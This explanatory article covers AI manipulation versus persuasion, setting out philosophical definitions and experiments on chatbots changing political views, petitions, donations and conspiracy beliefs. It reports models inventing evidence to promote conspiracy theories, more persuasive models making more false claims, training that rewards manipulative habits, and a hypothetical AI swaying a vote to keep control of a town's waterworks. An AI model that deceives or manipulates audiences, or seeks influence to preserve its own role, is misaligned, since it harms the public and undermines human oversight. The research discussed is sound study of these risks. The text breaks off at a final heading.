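# How AI systems can manipulate public audiences through stories and the steering of events

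## What is manipulation, and how does it differ from persuasion?

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers have tried to define the difference for about half a century. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical, because software now talks with people, writes for them and selects much of what they read.

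The software that generates the text is usually a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Developers then shape the model's behavior through further training, called post-training. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, or into a campaigner that argues for a cause.

Suppose a town votes in June on whether to replace an old dam, and the campaign for a new dam has a language model. The model could argue for replacement by chatting with residents online about the inspection reports, the age of the concrete and the price of repairs. It could also write a story about a family who lived below a dam that burst. Such a story is a narrative, an account of particular events, linked by cause and time, usually with characters. And if the council uses the same model to draw up its calendar, the model could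 schedule the engineer's public hearing for the last week before the vote instead of July. Every word at the hearing might be true, but residents would still be thinking about cracked concrete when they voted. This is event steering, which means influencing opinion by affecting which events happen, when they happen, or which of them people hear about.

The route alone doesn't determine whether influence is manipulative. The argument may mislead readers by leaving out every reassuring inspection. The family's story may give readers a more accurate sense of the danger than a probability would, and a hearing before a vote is normally a good thing.

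Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that a person can inspect and reject. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as the model would if it invented an inspection report. Coercion doesn't impair a person's reasoning but leaves them only one acceptable choice, for example by threatening to cut off the water of anyone who votes no. Writers on AI mostly treat deception as one kind of manipulation and coercion as something separate.

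Writers agree less about what "persuasion" means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect, and contrasts it with manipulation. Others use it for both fair and unfair means of influence. The broader use suits the experimental evidence better, because survey scales measure a change of mind regardless of what caused it.

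### Four accounts and their trouble cases

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence: intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them. Persuaders and coercers, by contrast, act openly. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel played, because they did not understand their own motives at the time.

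The hidden-influence definition fits the council calendar well, because residents can see the hearing but not that somebody chose the date for its effect on the vote. It fits nagging poorly. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times hides neither the method nor the aim, yet most people would call the campaign manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation, and they hold that, strictly speaking, the manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware. That may be right about some guilt trips, but it doesn't fit the teenager, who never tried to conceal anything. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also insists that manipulation is sometimes overt. The hidden-influence definition is still used for AI, as in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective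 that the user cannot see. It suits chatbots, whose users ordinarily cannot see the operator's instructions.

An older idea is that manipulators bypass or subvert reason. Robert Noggle surveys the debate in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) and shows how hard it is to define "bypass". If it means that reasoning plays no part at all, only things like hypnosis and an imaginary, fully effective kind of subliminal advertising count as manipulation, which excludes everyday guilt trips. If it covers every non-rational influence, graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets count as manipulation, and so does dressing up for a job interview.

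Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, challenges the idea that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason by describing manipulators who need their targets to reason. In one example, a candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at every rally so that religious voters will sensibly infer that he is one of them. A defender of the idea can reply that he subverted their reasoning by giving them bad information. Gorin therefore adds a second example, in which a man stands to inherit from a cousin who believes that life without God would not be worth living. Knowing this, the man brings him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find. The cousin reflects on them, accepts them and ends his life, though nobody has clouded his judgement or exploited a bias. One can still object that his choice was unreasonable, but the dispute is then about what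 counts as a good reason, rather than whether his reasoning was bypassed. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate using only good reasons and sound arguments. If he is right, checking that an AI's claims are accurate is not enough to rule out manipulation.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention fixed on something that matters little to the choice. The standard example is Iago, who talks Othello into jealousy. The account has trouble with peer pressure, the usual counterexample, because a boy who smokes to keep his friends may be right that they would otherwise drop him. Philosophers also disagree about who decides what is faulty. Some go by what the manipulator believes to be faulty, but that test is hard to apply to software because it is unclear whether the system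 has such beliefs.

The pressure account explains the case of the smoking boy. It places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than a reasonable person could be expected to resist. A doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug falls between the two. But Iago puts no pressure on Othello, so the pressure account cannot explain the case that the trickery account explained best. Most supporters of the pressure account claim only that *some* manipulation is pressure.

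The obvious fix is to count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. This definition covers far more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle himself proposes that both work by inducing a mistake, which is a faulty state of mind in the case of trickery and a choice against one's own better judgement in the case of pressure. Other philosophers have given up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary.

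Nearly every account of manipulation has trouble classifying the deliberate timing of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts that the political scientist William Riker described tactics such as gerrymandering as "structuring the world so you can win". Some philosophers call that manipulation of the situation, while others, such as Claudia Mills, use the word only for tampering with what goes on inside a person. Holding the hearing early puts no pressure on residents and gives them no false beliefs, and whether they are giving the dam's safety too much attention depends on how dangerous the dam is.

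### Definitions made for AI

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. Klenk (2024) drops this assumption in *Rethinking Manipulation*. On his view, influence is manipulative when it serves some goal and the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the target. For example, a video site's "watch next" system selects whatever keeps people watching, regardless of whether a given video gives anyone a reason to watch it. On this account, the system manipulates even if no engineer meant to mislead anyone. The definition is broad, and Klenk concedes that avoiding an overly broad verdict on generative AI remains a key challenge.

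*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four features that could be used to define manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but does not commit to a single definition.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. A diagram can show this with arrows from the system's decisions, through what they affect, to its reward. If a path runs from a decision through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. A recommender rewarded for viewing time has such a path, because making users more predictable makes it easier to keep them watching. A system may not act on its incentive, for example because its training was too short or it is not capable enough.

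The intent criterion is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they explicitly make no claim about machine minds. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but one possible test is to change how the user responds and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Without the criterion, a system that misled someone once, by accident, while trying out random actions would count as a manipulator.

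Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to say what they must be unaware of, which could be that a system is running at all, how it makes its choices, or how its developers trained it. Carroll and colleagues propose that influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. That definition of coercion seems too broad, because it would include a teenager's nagging.

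Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people change their views all the time without being manipulated. To estimate how a voter's views would have changed without a recommender, one has to decide whether the alternative is another company's recommender, posts in order of date, or no platform at all. That decision involves political judgement. True statements can also be used to manipulate, as when someone mentions real recent crashes to keep a friend off a plane.

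El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wanted definitions that could be applied to a model's output. They treat persuasion as a broad category that includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Output is rationally persuasive when it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative when it is likely to have such effects by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade users' decision-making. The definition of manipulation does not mention intent or covertness, which makes it much easier to apply to a transcript.

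They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way a person is influenced. Manipulation causes it by damaging the person's autonomy as a decision-maker, whatever the result. Outcome harm comes from the results of the influence. For example, if an AI used good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the person then developed an eating disorder, there would be outcome harm but no process harm. If the dam campaign used distorted reports to frighten residents into building a dam that later saved the town, there would be process harm despite the good outcome.

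El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about her body in the same session. It therefore makes more sense to look for particular manipulative techniques within a conversation than to give the whole conversation one label.

### Where the goal comes from

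The dam campaign's manager uses an AI model as a tool to get what she wants. Because the intention is hers, the older definitions apply to her with little difficulty. If she also hides who is behind the messages and organises them on a large enough scale, she is running an influence operation, which is an organised campaign to sway a public while concealing its source.

A training goal can reward influence even when nobody wants manipulation. Developers often improve language models by collecting people's judgements of their answers, building a scoring system that predicts those judgements, and training the model to score well. This strengthens whatever wins approval, including habits that win it unfairly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an authoritative tone, which may lead raters to approve of wrong answers. A model can also produce manipulative text without such an incentive,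 by imitating manipulators in the novels it learned from. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system manipulates or only does something similar, but Carroll and colleagues insist that its designers remain responsible either way.

The remaining possibility is an AI that pursues a goal nobody gave it. If the town's model came to favour whichever result would keep it in charge of the waterworks, although no one had set that goal or attached a reward to the vote, swaying voters would be a means to that end. Carroll and colleagues cite research in which systems behaved perfectly in training and then pursued different goals in unfamiliar settings, so the idea has some basis. It still takes much more evidence to establish than the other two possibilities, because the same persuasive message could come from a campaign manager's instruction, a habit that training rewarded, or a goal of the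 system's own. The remedies also differ, since a law can deter the manager and a developer can change a training goal, but people would first have to discover a goal that nobody chose.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the usual design. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people recruited through crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with a language model for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards on a screen. Everyone then rated their belief again and completed tasks that tested whether they would act on it, including one that involved money.

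The control group is needed because people's positions on these scales also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. For example, if both groups start at an average of 50, and the chat group ends at 58 and the control group at 52, the effect of the chat is 6 points rather than 8. Researchers usually call this a percentage-point shift, but it does not mean that 6 per cent of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten by 60, and someone who moves from 30 to 36 still disagrees.

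The choice of control group matters just as much. In these studies the control group read cards that were also slanted towards one option, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A comparison with people who read nothing on the topic would measure something different, and could easily show a larger effect for the same chatbot.

A shift also doesn't show *how* the model achieved it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured the process separately, by counting manipulative cues in what the model wrote. They gave the model a covert goal in two versions. In one, they instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they left out those instructions and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how far people moved. Because the researchers supplied the goal in both versions, the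 study shows how a model behaves when someone directs it to influence people, but it cannot show whether a model would seek influence for ends of its own.

All of this took place in sessions that people had signed up for. Simon argues that the hard part of persuasion in ordinary life is getting someone's attention, which the experiment provides automatically.

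## How persuasive is AI in conversation, compared with people?

For several years, the best answer was that AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. In 2023, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. Their analysis came too early to cover much research on modern chatbots.

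Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled only experiments that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. They included seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small. The pooled value was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

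The individual results varied a lot around that average. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced. In seven of the 12, people read a single message instead of having a conversation.

One of the seven studies had already suggested that AI is more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz for a reward while a persuader in the chat argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive in both cases than humans who had an incentive to succeed. Its influence faded over repeated interactions, while the humans' influence did not. But the human persuaders were ordinary crowd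 workers, so the experiment didn't show how AI compares with people who are especially good at persuasion.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), compared chatbots with each other. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models, which argued for the statement, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues and leaned left about as often as right. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

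This study had 42,357 different participants. Some accounts give the figure as 76,977, which is the total across three successive experiments and counts returning participants more than once.

Talking to a model changed people's views more than reading what it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, shifted readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted people by 2.9 points more. Earlier in 2025, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither conversation nor tailoring to the reader was clearly better than a generic message. The later study was much larger and could detect smaller differences, so its result on conversation deserves more weight.

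Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with an extra 1.6 points. Among open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, the increase was 1.8 points. Among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed training methods, size made no reliable difference. Two releases of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

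The difference between the two releases suggests that post-training matters a great deal. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this directly by training models to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no significant difference. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a separate scoring model that predicted how far a reply would move the other person. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that open models achieved without it. It also made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o release. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

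It isn't settled which kind of training works best. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues and found nearly the opposite pattern. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. Texts by GPT-4 moved readers no further than a neutral text did. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because nobody in this experiment conversed with a model and the training data were different.

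People have worried about arguments tailored to the individual since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used them on voters in 2016. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments. In the simplest, the model saw the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two also trained the models using details such as age, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point.

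The instructions given to the model mattered more. Models achieved a shift of 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Telling them to use stories was less effective than telling them to use facts. Two techniques with good support from earlier research on human persuaders, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. These techniques may suit people better than machines, because a listener may not believe that a chatbot cares about the answer.

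### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers then looked at what the persuasive conversations had in common. They used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations, and professional fact-checkers tested a sample of its work. Claim density is the number of such claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in one conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, about 0.3 points per extra claim. Differences in claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested.

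This is strong evidence of a link, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions rather than the number of facts, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or the order of its arguments.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o release was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The same release was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Selecting replies with the scoring model also reduced accuracy, by 2.2 points.

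Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated how far AI could shift people's opinions if someone combined the best model, training and instructions. The estimated shift averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of which were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across the whole study.

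The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, versions that made more false ones were no more persuasive, and explicitly telling the model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either. The dam campaign could therefore mislead residents unintentionally if its manager told the model to cite as much evidence as possible, because some of that evidence would probably be wrong.

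### Candidates in real elections

People may have no firm view on many of those 707 issues, but most voters have already made up their minds about a presidential candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during national campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation with a model that argued for one candidate. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

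The US experiment involved 2,306 citizens before the 2024 election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Czarnek told the news site Science in Poland that the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The health site The Doctor Will See You Now gives the shift towards Trump as 1.51 points. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate changed only slightly.

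AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the shift of 3.9 points was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This compares one conversation of about six minutes with one advertisement, so it doesn't show how a chatbot campaign would compare with an advertising campaign, which can reach millions of people who never agreed to take part.

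The shifts were much larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points. This may be because voters there knew less about the candidates than Americans knew about Trump and Harris. Earlier research on campaigns found that people are easier to persuade when they have less information.

The experiments in Canada and Poland also provide better evidence that much of the chatbots' persuasive effect comes from facts, because some participants talked to a chatbot that was instructed not to use facts and evidence. This reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78 per cent in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference in either country. The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, with a median score of 90 out of 100. But in all three countries the models made inaccurate claims more often when they argued for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to remain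 truthful.

### Against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows how AI compares with skilled persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought out such people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human or AI. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy questions and measured shifts in opinion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers used several leading models and instructed all of them to argue using facts and evidence.

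The researchers began with 132 ordinary crowd workers. To find more persuasive people, they held an online tournament in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks and four rounds to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid research time. The top prize was £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations.

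| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Skill clearly helped, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the ordinary crowd workers did. But the AI moved people further than the debaters, by between 3.1 and 6.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each crowd worker and debater, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups.

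The researchers then brought back forty-three of the debaters to learn from the AI in two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

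### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI usually wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

The restriction also cut the number of claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups and versions in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. Accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was no longer significant. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much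 they had learned by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation.

Still, the restriction changed length, speed and claim density together, and the 89 per cent comes from comparing only 13 group averages. The experiments also don't show why more claims would be more persuasive. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. This last possibility would be much more worrying, because it comes close to exploiting a mental shortcut.

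Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested instead that language models persuade better because they sound more certain. The later study doesn't support this. Its AI used fewer emphatic words than the people it was compared with, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for such wording didn't reduce its lead.

The rules of the experiment may have made the humans slower than they would be in practice. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign volunteer could paste from a file of prepared answers and start typing at any time. The humans' rate of 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think, which is far slower than ordinary speech. The AI's lead in text may therefore be weak evidence about how it would compare with a person talking on a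 doorstep.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month. In the US election experiment, roughly a third remained after about 41 days.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting their participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on policy questions, 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but the decline is far too large for analysis choices to explain.

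The effect that remained after ten months suggests that some people really had changed their minds. A common worry about survey experiments is that people report a change because they think the researchers want one, but few would keep that up for ten months. But a shift of 1.9 points is small, and a campaign that needed a lasting change would have to talk to people more than once. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, or whether people would tire of them as they did in the quiz experiment. Lasting effects matter less to a campaign with a fixed voting day, because it can hold its conversations in the final week.

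### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually need people to vote, sign or pay, and higher agreement on a rating scale is only a step towards such action. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more. About 4.5 months later, participants received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation on donations.

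Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Unlike shifts on a scale, these figures mean that about 13 or 20 more people in every hundred signed.

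Surprisingly, the methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found a correlation of 0.05 between their effects on support for a petition and their effects on signing it. In the second, they compared eight persuasive strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Presenting facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the model could combine all the strategies.

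The result undermines the assumption that whatever shifts opinion ratings most will also shift votes most. But the correlations compare methods, so they don't show that the people who signed were unmoved by what they heard. With only 15 and eight methods to compare, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship, especially since every strategy in the second experiment was fairly good at producing signatures.

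A plausible explanation is that different people responded in different ways. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Someone who agrees that child poverty is a scandal doesn't need more statistics about it, but may need a prompt to sign. Facts can still help if they concern the action itself. In the donation experiment, the AI had instructions to explain what a gift to Save the Children would achieve, and it did very well.

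### What paid volunteers can show

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, and the UK studies paid them. Because they were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a debater, their willingness to participate can't explain why one group was persuaded more than the other. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found almost the same results after weighting their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education. They argue that the ranking of techniques should carry over to other groups better than the exact size of the effects. That seems right for opinions, but the petition results are a reason for caution about behaviour.

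Such experiments can't show how many people would choose to have the conversation. Participants in the *Science* study would have received the same fee for stopping after two exchanges but averaged seven, so they evidently didn't find it a chore. However, they had already set the time aside. If one resident in fifty agreed to chat with the dam campaign's model, and it moved each of them by 10 points, the average opinion in the town would shift by 0.2 points. An opponent using its own model might cancel out that shift.

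The stakes were also low, and everyone was talking to a stranger. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote, and a neighbour people have known for twenty years may be more persuasive than a debating champion. The research teams also overlap. Hackenburg and Tappin worked on all three of the UK studies, and David Rand, a computational social scientist, was a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers. The agreement between the results is therefore weaker confirmation than four separate teams would have provided.

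Simon's point that getting people's attention is the hard part applies most clearly to a campaign that must draw people to its own chatbot. It applies less to companies whose assistants people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to such assistants every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt a public contest just by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

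## Does AI persuade as well when it misleads?

A company that decides which positions its models argue for could choose a false one. How well that would work depends partly on whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. Truth might help because people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and a true claim usually has better evidence behind it. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and people can rarely check it during a conversation.

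Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* describes experiments, published in 2024, in which a chatbot argued with more than 2,000 people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the change lasted for at least two months. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the approach also worked on theories that were only days old. Researchers tested it on 1,514 Americans soon after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when few facts were available. But the chatbot was always instructed to correct people, so these experiments couldn't show how well it would persuade them if instructed to mislead.

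### The same model, arguing both ways

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

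One experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. This version raised belief in the theory by 13.7 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard version did about the same, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made no noticeable difference.

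The experiments had no control group, so these figures show how belief changed from before the conversation to after it. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups is still good evidence that the model changed people's beliefs, because participants were randomly assigned to a side. The claim that the two effects are equal is less certain. If belief would have dropped by two points after any conversation, the model raised it by more than 15 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by only about 10 when debunking one.

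The averages also obscure how much more often truthful arguments produced large changes in belief. With the unsafeguarded model, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for the theory. Misleading arguments more often persuaded people that there might be some truth in the theory.

Participants didn't seem to think less of the model for its misleading arguments. In the same experiment, they rated its arguments for conspiracies slightly stronger than its arguments against them (4.1 vs. 3.8 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after the arguments for conspiracies. The paper is inconsistent about whether this held across all four experiments. People who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more, whether the model argued for or against a conspiracy, while frequent users of AI changed theirs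 less. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

### Corrections and instructions to be accurate

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy. These participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that was given the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. Among people who had talked to the unsafeguarded model, the correction lowered belief by 17.7 points, to almost 6 points below where it started. Among those who had talked to the standard model, belief ended about 3 points below where it started.

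So the new beliefs could be corrected, at least within minutes of forming. But in ordinary life, people are unlikely to get a point-by-point rebuttal of a misleading conversation from someone who has read the transcript. Because every misled participant got a correction straight away, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

It would be better to stop the model from misleading people in the first place. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This left debunking as effective as before but made promoting conspiracies much less effective. The model didn't promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In those conversations,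 belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

The instruction also made the model less persuasive even when it argued for the theory as it was told to. Its effect was 64 per cent of that of standard GPT-4o without the instruction. That is a large reduction for one added instruction, but whoever writes the instructions can easily leave it out.

A developer can build the restraint into the model instead. The last experiment compared four leading models at the time, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence:

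| Model | Rise in belief when told to promote the theory | Fall in belief when told to debunk it | False claims when told to promote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |

The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued for the conspiracy in only about a fifth of the conversations where it had instructions to. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused outright in most of the rest. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. On average, the people it was supposed to convince of a conspiracy ended up 14 points less convinced. This shows that a capable commercial model can resist such instructions, and that the other three developers hadn't achieved this with their ordinary safeguards.

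Chatbots do much better when they aren't told to mislead. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. Though far from perfect, this result suggests that the large effects in the conspiracy experiments depended on someone telling the model to mislead.

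### Believing a theory and posting about it

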